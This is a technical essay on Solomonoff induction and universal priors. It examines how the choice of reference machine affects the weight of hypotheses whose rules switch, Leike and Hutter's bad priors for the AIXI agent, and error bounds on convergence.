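The 34-bit and 36-bit numerals come from the table of record holders in BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus*. The others are straightforward constructions, and shorter programs may exist for any of the models in the table. Among these programs, a switch at step 10 takes more bits than one at step $2^{256}$. The number 16 takes few bits because it is a tower of twos, which can be written in the language by applying a numeral to itself. The plain numeral for ten takes $5 \times 10 + 6 = 56$ bits because each of its ten applications has to be written out.

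The remaining 23 bits of each gap come from prepending the zeros and changing the rule. None come from an "if", because the program contains no test.

A plain numeral for $n$ takes $5n+6$ bits, so writing an arbitrary T near a million this way would take about five million bits. This is related to the earlier difficulty with feeding raw bits to the lambda calculus. Tromp notes that the language of bare terms isn't additively optimal, so his programs consist of an encoded term followed by arbitrary binary data. The machine applies the term to the data, which makes the machine optimal.

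An arbitrary T can then be supplied as data. Tromp proves that the numeral for any $n$ has a self-delimiting program of at most 139 bits plus the length of $n$ in the Levenshtein code, which records a number's length, the length of that length, and so on. For a T with 20 bits after its leading one, the code takes 33 bits, so the bound is 172 bits. Most of those bits encode the decoder, which is the same for every T.

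The prime sequence has a 1 at every prime position and a 0 everywhere else, so a model that predicts it changes its prediction infinitely often. Tromp has a self-delimiting program of 176 bits for this sequence. Among known programs, generating it takes about as many bits as specifying one arbitrary seven-digit number.

The number of extra bits also depends on how the parts are combined. Tromp bounds the number of bits needed to describe a pair when the second part may use the shortest program for the first, and the bound includes a constant of 657 bits. A wrapper that lets A use P's program could save most of $K(A)$, but with a general-purpose construction like this one, the saving would have to exceed hundreds of bits to be worthwhile. The special-purpose program above does far better for the running pair, so the constant in a general formula may be much larger than the number of extra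 bits a particular case needs.

### The table of a Turing machine

Every step of a Turing machine is a test, so with two symbols each state has two entries in the table. An entry combines one of two symbols to write, one of two directions and one of $n$ next states, which gives $4n$ possibilities, plus two for writing a symbol and halting. The whole table therefore takes

$$2n \log_2(4n+2)$$

bits. That is 44.6 bits for five states and 56.4 for six, so the sixth state costs about 12 bits. Tromp uses a simpler encoding that gives each entry a whole number of bits, and six states then take 60 bits and seven take 70.

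In this encoding, a state that ignores the symbol under the head still has two entries, which are identical. It takes exactly as many bits as a state that does something different for each symbol. Branching on the current symbol therefore adds no bits. The number of bits depends on the number of states.

The number of bits an extra state adds also depends on the size of the machine. Each table entry must be able to specify any state, so entries get longer as the machine grows. Going from 100 to 101 states adds about 20 bits, compared with 12 for going from five to six.

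The simplest machine for S, with a separate output tape, uses a chain of states. For T = 10, ten states each print a 0 and pass to the next, and an eleventh prints 1s forever. None of the eleven states uses the symbol it reads, so the machine has no effective branch. Its table still takes about 122 bits, roughly 116 more than a one-state machine for P, which takes about 5.

For T = 1,000, the chain has 1,001 states and its table takes about 24,000 bits. A machine that keeps a binary counter on its work tape has more control flow, because it works by testing symbols. But it needs far fewer states, so its program is shorter.

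The number of bits needed to specify T can also differ greatly between the two languages. In Tromp's comparison, a number larger than Graham's number, a huge number from combinatorics, takes 49 bits in binary lambda calculus. The smallest Turing machine known to exceed it has 14 states, which take 168 bits. For the still larger Loader's number, the figures are 1,850 and 24,360 bits. Tromp attributes much of the difference to how hard it is to program Turing machines, so better machines may narrow it. But these are the figures people can currently justify for the bits a late switch requires, and they differ by far more than the 4 bits of a conditional.

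### All the switching times together

The Kraft inequality limits the total weight that a mixture can give to the switching models for all T. For any prefix-free code, the numbers $2^{-\text{length}}$ for all the codewords add up to at most one, which generalizes the earlier point about coin flips.

Now fix a program $p$ for P, a program $a$ for A and the wrapper of $c$ bits, and let the self-delimiting code for T run over all switching times. The total weight of the resulting programs is

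$$\sum_T 2^{-(c + |p| + |a| + \ell(T))} = 2^{-c}\, 2^{-(|p|+|a|)} \sum_T 2^{-\ell(T)} \;\le\; 2^{-c}\, 2^{-(|p|+|a|)},$$

where $|p|$ and $|a|$ are the lengths of the two programs and $\ell(T)$ is the length of T's code. All programs of the form "wrapper, P, A, T" together have at most $2^{-c}$ times the weight of the programs for P and A joined. If the wrapper has 20 bits, that is about a millionth.

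The compact code gives any particular 20-bit T a weight of $2^{-29}$, about one in 500 million. There are $2^{20}$ such strings, so their total weight is $2^{-9}$, or one in 512. A mixture therefore gives far more probability to the rule changing somewhere between about one million and two million steps than to it changing at any single step in that range. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of all ranges sum to at most 1.

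The same argument covers the later rule. The programs for A are also self-delimiting, so summing over every possible $a$ gives another factor of at most one. Together, all programs in which this wrapper switches from $p$ to anything at any time have at most $2^{-c}$ times the weight of $p$ alone, which is small if the wrapper is long, no matter how many changes are possible.

This bound applies only to those programs, not to every program for a switching model. The lambda calculus program for S contains no copy of P's program and no wrapper of this kind. The bound still covers a six-state clock that sets the switching time, since the clock's table can serve as T. But a program whose ordinary operation produces a change of rule has nothing that corresponds to $c$. The wrapper may also be much shorter on a different machine. If the machine provides "switch from one program to another" as a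 basic operation with a one-bit code, the bound is one half.

### Why more branching doesn't mean a longer program

A theorem that hypotheses with more branches always have longer descriptions would first need a way to count a hypothesis's branches, since only programs have them. A natural choice is the smallest number of tests in any program that computes the hypothesis, but this count has a fixed maximum, so it can't keep rising with description length. The maximum exists because we can store any program as data and let one fixed interpreter run it, which leaves the interpreter's tests as the only ones in the code. Tromp's universal machine, which does this for binary lambda calculus, takes 232 bits. Every computable hypothesis therefore has a program with no more tests than the interpreter, whether its description takes a hundred bits or a billion.

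Counting the tests in the shortest program doesn't help either. Loops and tests often make a program shorter, as with the thousand zeros above. Inserting a test into a program makes it longer, but a shorter and quite different program may produce the new behaviour.

For example, a machine could have unlimited memory, divided into 32-bit registers, and a built-in instruction that adds one to a register. A register can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295, and adding one more returns it to zero. A plain hypothesis about a sequence of numbers is that each observation is the number of steps so far. Another is that this holds until step 4,294,967,296, when the observations start again from zero.

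The program for the second hypothesis, the one that switches, outputs a register, adds one and repeats. The program for the plain hypothesis has to test whether the register is full, carry into a second register, and carry into a third if the second fills, so it is longer and contains more tests. The second hypothesis gets its T from the width of the registers, which is part of the machine and takes up no bits in the program.

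The upper bound, that S needs at most $K(A) + K(T) + c$ bits more than P, still holds on this machine because a negative gap satisfies it.

### Does the prior count simplicity twice?

So far the comparison has mostly used the shortest program for each model. The coin-flip form of the prior counts every program, so a simple hypothesis might gain twice, once because its shortest program is short and again because it has many programs. A participant in the online discussion *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* proposed this after reading about singular learning theory, which explains neural networks' bias toward simple functions by the number of parameter settings that produce them.

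The argument uses dead code, text in a program that the machine never executes. Padding a 1,000-bit program with 1,000 arbitrary bits of dead code gives $2^{1000}$ programs of about 2,000 bits with the same output. A rival hypothesis whose shortest program has 2,000 bits has no room for padding at that length. The hypothesis with the shorter program therefore seems to be ahead by a factor of about $2^{1000}$ before any length penalty.

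One reply does the sum. If marking off the dead code takes $g$ bits, each padded program has weight $2^{-(2000+g)}$. All $2^{1000}$ of them together have $2^{-(1000+g)}$, so the hypothesis's weight goes from $2^{-1000}$ to

$$2^{-1000}\,(1 + 2^{-g}).$$

With $g = 10$ that is an increase of a tenth of one per cent. The increase stays small when padding of every other length is included, because the Kraft inequality also limits the total over all self-delimiting pieces of dead code. The same padding can also be added to the rival's program, so both weights rise by the same small factor and the ratio stays at $2^{1000}$.

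A flat prior over all programs below some enormous length yields nearly the same odds as weighting programs by length, as in Rathmanner and Hutter's derivation from equal weights. Weighting by length and counting programs are two ways to derive the same preference for shorter programs, and the prior applies that preference only once.

The number of programs grows exponentially with length and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so the average weight of programs of a given length must fall at least exponentially as length increases. A prior can still give half its weight to any single long program. The further reply that any prior must penalise length at least exponentially therefore doesn't show that a particular switching model must have a low weight.

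Counting every program can even favour the larger machine. The formula above allows about 27 trillion tables with five states, but Tromp puts the number of five-state machines that behave differently at about 663 billion. That is an average of 40 tables per behaviour, or a little over 5 bits. Much of this duplication comes from renaming states. With the starting state fixed, the other four can be labelled in 24 ways without changing what the machine does. With six states there are 120 ways. If a machine uses all its states, adding the sixth therefore gives five times as many copies, which offsets 2.3 bits. When every table counts, the sixth state adds about 9.5 bits instead of about 12. Experiments that run all the small machines and tally their outputs count these copies automatically.

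One participant in the discussion argued that having many codes is a way of being simple, and compared it to symmetries in physics, where many descriptions correspond to one state of affairs. By Levin's 1974 coding theorem, the distinction between having many codes and having one short code hardly matters for the probability of a finite string.

There is no such guarantee for whole hypotheses. The proof of the coding theorem relies on running all programs in parallel and noting which ones print the string. Doing the same for world-models would require recognising when two programs agree on every possible history, and no algorithm can do that in general. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* concludes that the theorem probably fails for hypotheses. If so, a model could have a large weight in the coin-flip prior because a great many long programs compute it,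 even though no short program does. If some switching model were like this, $2^{-K(S)}$ would understate its weight by more than any fixed factor could correct, and counting the bits of its shortest program would not reveal the error.

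## Can a universal machine favour branching hypotheses?

A universal machine can favour branching hypotheses, and a few lines are enough to define one that does. The machine below has a switch in its rules. The machines in the previous section were not designed with switching models in mind.

### A machine that reverses the order

Let W be the operation that copies a sequence but inverts every bit from a fixed step T on. (It is unrelated to Bédard's machine W.) W turns P's endless zeros into S, and it turns S back into P. Starting from a reference machine U, define a new machine V by two rules:

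$$V(0p) = W(U(p)), \qquad V(11111p) = U(p).$$

If a program starts with 0, V runs the rest as U would and inverts the output from step T on. If it starts with five ones, V runs the rest as U would and leaves the output unchanged. Programs that start any other way print nothing.

Suppose S is 40 bits longer than P on U, so the prior on U favours P by about a trillion to one. V has two routes to each model:

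| Model | Length by the route 0 | Length by the route 11111 |
|---|---|---|
| P | $K_U(P) + 41$ | $K_U(P) + 5$ |
| S | $K_U(P) + 1$ | $K_U(P) + 45$ |

Only the shorter route to each model counts, so P takes $K_U(P)+5$ bits on V and S takes $K_U(P)+1$. The prior on V therefore favours S by a factor of $2^4 = 16$. The gap has shifted by 44 bits, from 40 to −4. V turns any gap above 4 bits into −4, for this pair and for every other model and its inverted twin.

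V is still universal by adjunction, the same sense of "universal" that *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) uses. U has a prefix-free list of codewords, one for each machine it imitates. Putting 11111 in front of every codeword gives a list for V that is also prefix-free.

The invariance theorem shows what the reversal requires. V runs U's programs with 5 extra bits. In the other direction, $K_U(S) \le K_V(S) + c_{V\to U}$ becomes

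$$K_U(P) + 40 \;\le\; K_U(P) + 1 + c_{V\to U},$$

so U needs an interpreter of at least 39 bits to run V's programs. The two constants sum to at least 44, as the earlier bound on reversals demands. An interpreter for V has to contain W, and therefore T. On U, the program for S has to specify T. On V, the number is part of the machine's rules, and any program can use it for one bit.

The priors from U and V make the same predictions before step T. W doesn't change the earlier bits, so in the coin-flip form V gives any data before step T exactly $1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32$ of the probability that U gives them. This factor cancels when we compute the odds for each of those bits. At step T, if U is nearly certain of a 0, V gives odds of about 16 to 1 for a 1.

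V doesn't need its second rule. Let V′ be the machine that always inverts, $V'(p) = W(U(p))$. V′ imitates a machine X when given the codeword that U uses for "X followed by W", because the two inversions cancel and leave X's output. V′ is therefore universal. It swaps the two lengths, so the prior on V′ favours S by a trillion to one. Each machine needs at least 40 bits to run the other's programs. U also equals V′ followed by W, so someone who started from V′ would describe U as the machine with an inversion added at step T. This is Goodman's exchange of "green" and "grue" applied to machines, and V′ is "gruesome" in Neth's sense.

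### How many switches one machine can favour

V favours one switching time. It gives no general advantage to models that switch at other steps, and no universal machine can favour all of them. If P has $L$ bits on some machine, any shorter model has a program of at most $L-1$ bits, which contributes at least $2^{-(L-1)}$ to the Kraft sum. Since that sum is at most 1, at most $2^{L-1}$ switching models can be shorter than P, and P is at least as short as all the others.

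That limit can be very high, though. For example, suppose that when a program starts with 0, the machine reads the compact code for a number T after it, then prints T zeros followed by endless ones. When a program starts with a thousand ones, the machine runs the rest as U would. P needs $K_U(P) + 1000$ bits on this machine, because no program that starts with 0 computes it. A switching time with 980 binary digits takes 999 bits in the compact code, so its switching model takes at most 1,000 bits. Every model that switches before about step $10^{295}$ therefore has a shorter description than P, which never switches.

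U could run this machine's programs with a fairly short interpreter, since "a thousand ones" is easy to describe. The bias comes from the thousand bits that the machine needs to run U's programs. So one can bias a machine towards a hypothesis either by giving that hypothesis a short codeword or by making the programs for nearly everything else long.

### Bad priors for an agent

AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, is an idealised agent that takes an action at every step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It weights all computable environments by a universal prior, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected sum of discounted future rewards.

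In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that the choice of universal machine can make this agent behave in almost any way, including badly.

Their indifference prior is for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1. The altered machine reads the first $m$ bits of its program as a mask, with one bit for each step, and runs the rest as an ordinary program for U. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action before passing it to that program. When the program's bits are chosen by fair coin flips, every mask is equally likely, so the action that reaches the environment is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent chose. Earlier steps reveal nothing about whether the next action will be swapped. The agent's expected reward is therefore the same for every policy (a rule that chooses an action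 for each history), and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

On this machine, an environment in which the actions keep their meaning throughout corresponds to a mask of all zeros, and one in which they swap at step 17, swap back at step 40 and so on corresponds to another mask. Every mask takes exactly $m$ bits, so a branch that swaps the actions within the first $m$ steps adds nothing to the description length. The construction fails if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps and the machine stays the same.

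The dogmatic prior does more specific damage. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, sensible or not. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

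where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It is still universal, because $\xi$ keeps a positive share and so every computable environment does too.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make the same predictions, so no observation changes the ratio of their weights. The hell environment keeps a posterior probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. A deviation earns nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so the agent values it at no more than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

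For example, suppose a machine has two buttons, where the left one gives an average reward of 0.3 and the right one always gives 1. Let $\pi$ be "always press left" and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. The agent values pressing right at less than 0.01 and pressing left at about 0.3, so it presses left. Even after ten billion presses, it is still 99% sure that pressing right leads to hell. Leike and Hutter give a similar case in sequence prediction, where the policy gets every third bit right, so the dogmatic agent does worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this particular problem, because later punishment doesn't affect its choice.

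The hell environment is a switching model whose condition is an action instead of a time. The version of the proof in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), resembles V even more closely. It gives every environment a twin that behaves identically under $\pi$ but turns into hell after a deviation from $\pi$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the twin takes 99% of the original environment's weight. V likewise gives every model a switching twin with a shorter program than the original.

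Leike's thesis adds a third case, the Gödel prior, aimed at AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl runs a policy only if it has a formal proof that the policy doesn't overstate its own value. The altered machine works like U but also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If it found one, it would output a value of 2, which is impossibly high. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds. But by Gödel's theorem they can't then prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that any policy is safe from this output, and the agent's list of verified policies stays empty.

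The two machines give the same output for every program, so all description lengths are equal and the prior is unchanged. However, an idle branch that doesn't affect the weights can still disable an agent that has to prove things about the machine.

### What the interpreters cost

Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the interpreters for the first two machines, and Leike adds the third. $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and PA is Peano arithmetic.

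| Prior | Bits U needs to run the bad machine | Bits the bad machine needs to run U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U) + K(m) + O(1)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon) + O(1)$ | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |
| Gödel | $K(U) + K(\text{PA}) + O(1)$ | 0 |

For an agent that lives a million steps, the indifference machine needs a million bits before it can run any of U's programs, so anyone who measured the interpreter would notice the bias. The dogmatic machine is much harder to detect. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it needs only 7 bits to run U's programs, and if $\pi$ is as simple as "always press left", the terms $K(\pi)$ and $K(\varepsilon)$ are small too. These few bits are enough to fix the agent's behaviour permanently, provided the reward from $\pi$ stays above $\varepsilon$.

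### Why an agent suffers more than a predictor

A predictor on machine V makes a bad forecast at step T, but it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, and drops S if that bit is a 0. For any computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's description length, and replacing U with V adds at most 5 bits to that length.

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Pressing the right-hand button once would settle whether hell follows, but the agent won't press it because it believes hell will follow. Anyone can test a hypothesis like grue by waiting for its date, but waiting doesn't test the hell hypothesis. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, draws the same contrast between passive learners, which overcome any bias in a universal prior given enough data, and agents, which may never do so.

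AIXI learns to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, whichever reference machine it uses. In the example, it learns that the left button gives a reward of 0.3. But it may never learn the value of policies it doesn't follow.

Dogmatic priors are an extreme case of a problem that affects every universal prior. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environment, and Leike's thesis gives a version of the proof. The agent has a safe action with a reward of one half and an exploratory action that has so far led to nothing better. At some point it judges that exploring is no longer worth the lost reward and stops. A switching model can be identical up to that point but reward exploration afterwards. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it keeps choosing the safe action and falls short of the best possible value by one half forever.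 So even on a machine where branches take many bits to encode, an agent can settle into a habit that loses reward after the rule changes.

One remedy is for the agent to explore more than it would if it only maximized expected reward. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it would ignore the threat of hell on about one draw in a hundred. Leike proves that the expected shortfall of such an agent tends to zero in every environment in the class, whatever the prior. But some threats are real, and an agent that eventually tries everything will also enter traps it can't leave.

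### Two standards that don't settle the matter

If some machines make AIXI behave absurdly, we would like a standard of good behaviour that rules those machines out. Leike and Hutter examine two possible standards.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal on every universal machine, but so is every other policy. If a rival policy differs from a policy $\pi$, there is a history after which the two act differently. We can then build an environment that replays this history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is $\pi$'s, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it can't dominate $\pi$. The environment only has to store one history and one action, so it is computable even when $\pi$ isn't. It is again a branching hypothesis, and its description may be extremely long,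 but Pareto optimality depends only on which environments are in the class, not on their weights.

Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, does use the weights. It scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$ and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected discounted reward in it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same prior. But if the agent has a suitable dogmatic prior and the test has another, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. AIXI can also score badly if the agent stays the same and the test changes. Suppose the test gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action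 leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while policies that start with a different action score at least 0.999. On another machine, an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI's universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice", on the grounds that it follows from first principles, and treats the Legg–Hutter score as a formal definition of machine intelligence. First principles may well support giving shorter programs more weight, but they don't determine which machine measures the length, and the scores depend on that choice. The paper also claims that no other agent has a higher expected reward "under this prior", which is correct but equally true of a dogmatic prior.

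### The reply that such machines are contrived

*Realism about the external world* (2026) states that the field's theorems all hold for every universal machine. By that standard, neither "the prior gives less weight to models that branch" nor "the prior gives more weight to models that branch" can be a theorem, since V is a counterexample to the first and U to the second, so universality alone gives no preference for simple control flow.

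The obvious reply is that nobody would choose V, because someone had to write the inversion and the number T into its rules. A reversal of 44 bits left at least 44 bits of evidence in the two interpreters. Leike and Hutter say that their bad machines should count as unnatural. The reply is a good argument against strong preferences for an arbitrary switch. If the switching time has no short description, a machine on which the switch adds few bits must contain that number or need many bits for P, and neither is likely to happen by accident.

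But calling V′ contrived because it needs a long interpreter on U assumes that U is the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter similarly point out that requiring short interpreters in both directions only moves the choice to the reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) acknowledges this and proposes agreeing on one machine with short interpreters for the machines its proofs use, after which the specific choice matters little. This is a sensible way to keep the constants in a theorem small, but it takes the agreement as given.

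The reply also works only if a harmful bias is large enough to look suspicious. A gap of 40 bits is, but if S is only 3 bits longer than P on U, two interpreters totalling 4 bits could be enough to reverse the order, and nobody would call such a machine rigged. The dogmatic machine, with its 7 bits, is nearly as inconspicuous. On the machine with 32-bit registers, a switch at step 4,294,967,296 took a shorter program than no switch, although the machine's design had nothing to do with that hypothesis.

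## Does evidence remove the dependence on the machine?

The usual reply to machines like V is that the choice of machine matters only at the start. As data accumulate, priors from different universal machines come to make the same predictions, so a bad choice does limited damage. Neth calls this the convergence reply. A theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978 supports it, but the theorem limits only the total error, not when it occurs, and with switching models the error may come late.

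### The error bound

Suppose a computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits. At each step, take the difference between the probability that $M$ gives to a 0 and the probability that $\mu$ gives to it, and square it. Hutter states Solomonoff's bound on the expected total as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M(0\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0\mid x_{<t}))^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + O(1),$$

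where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sequences that $\mu$ may generate. An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if the squares tend to zero, so $M$'s predictions approach those of $\mu$ with probability 1.

The proof uses dominance, $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms gives $\ln(\mu(x)/M(x)) \le K(\mu)\ln 2$, however long $x$ is. This logarithm is a sum with one term per step, and each term compares the probabilities that $\mu$ and $M$ gave to the bit that occurred. On average, each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities at that step. The expected total squared error is therefore at most $\frac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2$.

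For $K(\mu) = 100$, the bound is 34.7, ignoring the $O(1)$ term. A step where $M$'s probability is off by at least 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such steps in the infinite sequence is at most about 138. If another machine needs 40 more bits for $\mu$, the bound rises to 48.5 and the number of steps to about 194. Both predictors approach $\mu$, so they also approach each other, and their expected total squared disagreement is at most about 166.

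When $\mu$ generates a single sequence, we can count mistakes directly. With logarithms to base 2, $M$'s loss over the whole sequence is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, and $M$ loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct bit less than half the probability. This can happen at most 100 times if $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, and at most 140 times if it is 140 bits. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that no bound can be much better for binary sequences, because a predictor can learn only one bit at each step.

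A result that holds with probability 1 can still have exceptions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that for each pair of universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends earlier results in which a universal predictor fails on some sequences that count as random by every computable test. These exceptions don't affect the running pair, because P and S are computable sequences and every universal prior converges on those.

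### Before the switch

For the running pair, no amount of data from before step T changes the prior odds between P and S. The same holds if the data are noisy. Suppose P gives a 0 probability 0.9 at every step, while S gives it 0.9 before T and 0.1 from then on. Both models give every bit before T the same probability, so those bits leave the odds unchanged. From T on, each 1 multiplies the odds of S over P by nine, and each 0 divides them by nine. Thirteen 1s in a row would then overcome a 40-bit prior preference for P.

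A false switching model is refuted at its switching time T, but models that switch later remain. In the noiseless case, $n$ zeros refute every model that switches before step $n$, and each model that switches later keeps its original odds against P. The combined weight of the switching models does fall, because fewer of them remain.

For example, suppose the branch and the later rule take 10 bits, and the compact code supplies T without its leading one. If P and these switching models are the only hypotheses, a mixture gives roughly the following probabilities:

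| Zeros seen | Next bit is a 1 | Rule changes at some later time |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ = 65,536 | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1 in 16,384 |
| $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion | $1 \times 10^{-16}$ | 1 in 32,768 |
| $2^{64}$, about $2 \times 10^{19}$ | $6 \times 10^{-27}$ | 1 in 65,536 |

Confidence about the next bit grows quickly, but the probability that the rule will ever change only halves each time the number of zeros is squared. If we use the true description lengths $K(T)$ instead of the compact code, this probability eventually falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, because some enormous switching times $T$ have short descriptions. So two people with different machines may agree about the next bit long before they agree about whether the pattern will last.

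### When the errors come

If S is true, the mixture predicts well until T and then makes one very bad prediction. Chernov and colleagues calculate that after $l$ zeros, $M$ gives a 1 a probability of at most about $2^{-K(l)}$, so if the sequence switches there, $M$ loses about $K(l)$ bits in one step. For an arbitrary T near a million this is 20 bits or more. The bound for S is $K(S)$ bits, which equals $K(T)$ up to a constant, so a single step can account for almost all the loss that the bound allows.

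The same thing happens with machine V from the previous section when P is true. V needs 5 extra bits to run U's programs, so its total loss can exceed U's by at most 5 bits. It loses 0.9 bits at the start because many of its programs print nothing. It then matches U until step T, where it gives odds of 16 to 1 for a 1, but the next bit is 0, and it loses the remaining 4.1 bits. V′, the machine that always inverts from step T on, loses 40 bits at that step. If T is a million, the million good forecasts before it do not reduce the loss at step T.

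In some cases, observing data greatly reduces the bound on future errors. Chernov and colleagues sought a bound on the error that remains after observing data $x$, and the natural guess was the description length of $\mu$ given $x$. Suppose every observation is the same random image of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel. The original bound allows for about 6.3 million bits of loss, the amount of information in the image. Once the predictor has seen the image, describing the rest of the sequence takes only a few bits, and their new bound shows that the total number of errors is a small constant.

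The natural guess is false in general, though. One counterexample is a model that outputs $l$ zeros followed by endless ones. Given the first $l$ zeros, this model has a short description, "change when this record ends", so the guess allows only a constant loss, but the actual loss is about $K(l)$ bits. Adding $K(l)$, the number of bits needed to specify the length of the record, corrects the bound. A predictor lacks this information when every symbol so far has been the same.

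According to Chernov and colleagues, nothing useful can be said about the accuracy of $M$ at a particular time, because $M$ is universal. For a simple class, such as independent draws from one fixed distribution, the error after $n$ observations is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a large sample supports confidence in the next prediction. No such rate holds for a class that contains every switching model. Someone who has watched a universal predictor succeed for a million steps can't tell from that record how much of its total error is still to come.

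### Averaging the models or choosing one

These bounds are for a mixture. A MAP predictor, which uses only the model with the highest posterior probability, can do much worse. This method is also studied under the name minimum description length (MDL). *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* reports that both predictors converge with probability 1 but that MDL can be exponentially slower. If $w$ is the prior weight of the true model, the bound on total squared error is of order $\ln(1/w)$ for the mixture and $1/w$ for MDL. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* shows that the second bound cannot be improved in general. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* applies these bounds to weights set by program length on a universal machine.

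If the true environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$, the bounds are about 69 for the mixture and $10^{30}$ for MAP. A machine that adds 40 bits to the environment's description raises the mixture's bound by about 28 and multiplies MAP's bound by about a trillion. Chernov and colleagues explain the difference informally by saying that an error by the mixture eliminates half of the environments, while an error by MAP may eliminate only one.

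The machine from the previous section on which P takes a thousand extra bits shows what this can mean for switching models. On that machine, a model that switches at T takes one bit plus the compact code for T. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros and MAP breaks ties in favour of the earliest switching time. After $n$ zeros, the shortest surviving model is the one that switches at step $n$, so MAP predicts a 1. The next zero rules out that model, and MAP selects the one that switches a step later, which is also wrong. This repeats at every step until about step $10^{295}$. If ties go to the latest switching time instead, MAP makes only about 980 errors over the same period, one for each length of T in binary.

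On the same machine, the mixture predicts well almost from the start. After 65,536 zeros, it gives a 1 a probability of about one in two million, even though the posterior probability of P is still below $2^{-990}$. Nearly all the weight is on models that predict the zeros will end, but these models place the end at different points, and almost all of them predict a 0 next.

MAP has an advantage when a false switching model has a small share of the posterior. If S has 1% and P has 99%, the mixture gives a 1 at step T a probability of 1%, while MAP uses only P. Doubling S's weight doubles the mixture's error but doesn't change the MAP prediction, because P still has the larger weight.

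### Untested actions

As the dogmatic prior showed, waiting doesn't test a hypothesis about an action that the agent never takes. Suppose P describes a world in which a lever does nothing, and Q agrees with P unless the agent pulls the lever. If the agent never pulls it, the weight of Q relative to P never changes. By contrast, the combined weight of the false switching models in the table above shrank as their dates passed.

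The convergence theorem still applies to such an agent, but only to what it observes after the actions it takes. One pull of the lever may not be enough. A model can combine both conditions, so that the lever has no effect until step 1,000. An agent that pulled it at step 10 has learned nothing about that model. It would have to keep pulling the lever, and for every finite set of pulls there is a model in which the effect starts after the last one.

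An agent that explores may still learn little from its feedback. Chernov and colleagues describe a predictor that has to guess a symbol that is the same at every step, but learns only whether each guess was right. With $2^{20}$ possible symbols, it may make more than a million wrong guesses, because each one rules out a single symbol. If it could see the symbol, it would need to see it only once. They note that the bound for learning from rewards can therefore be $2^{K(\mu)}$ instead of $K(\mu)$. A reference machine that adds 40 bits to $K(\mu)$ would then multiply the possible number of errors by about a trillion.

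### Neth's dilemma

All these results concern a predictor that no program can compute. Defenders of universal priors usually answer that we can approximate such a predictor, for instance by limiting the time spent searching for short programs. Neth argues that this answer undermines the convergence reply.

The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor $p$, the construction runs $p$ at each step and chooses a bit to which $p$ gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence D is computable because $p$ is. The squared error of $p$ on D is at least one quarter at every step, so its total error is infinite, whereas a universal prior has a finite total error on every computable sequence. Every computable approximation to a universal prior therefore lacks the property that made the errors finite, and gives probability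 zero to some computable sequence.

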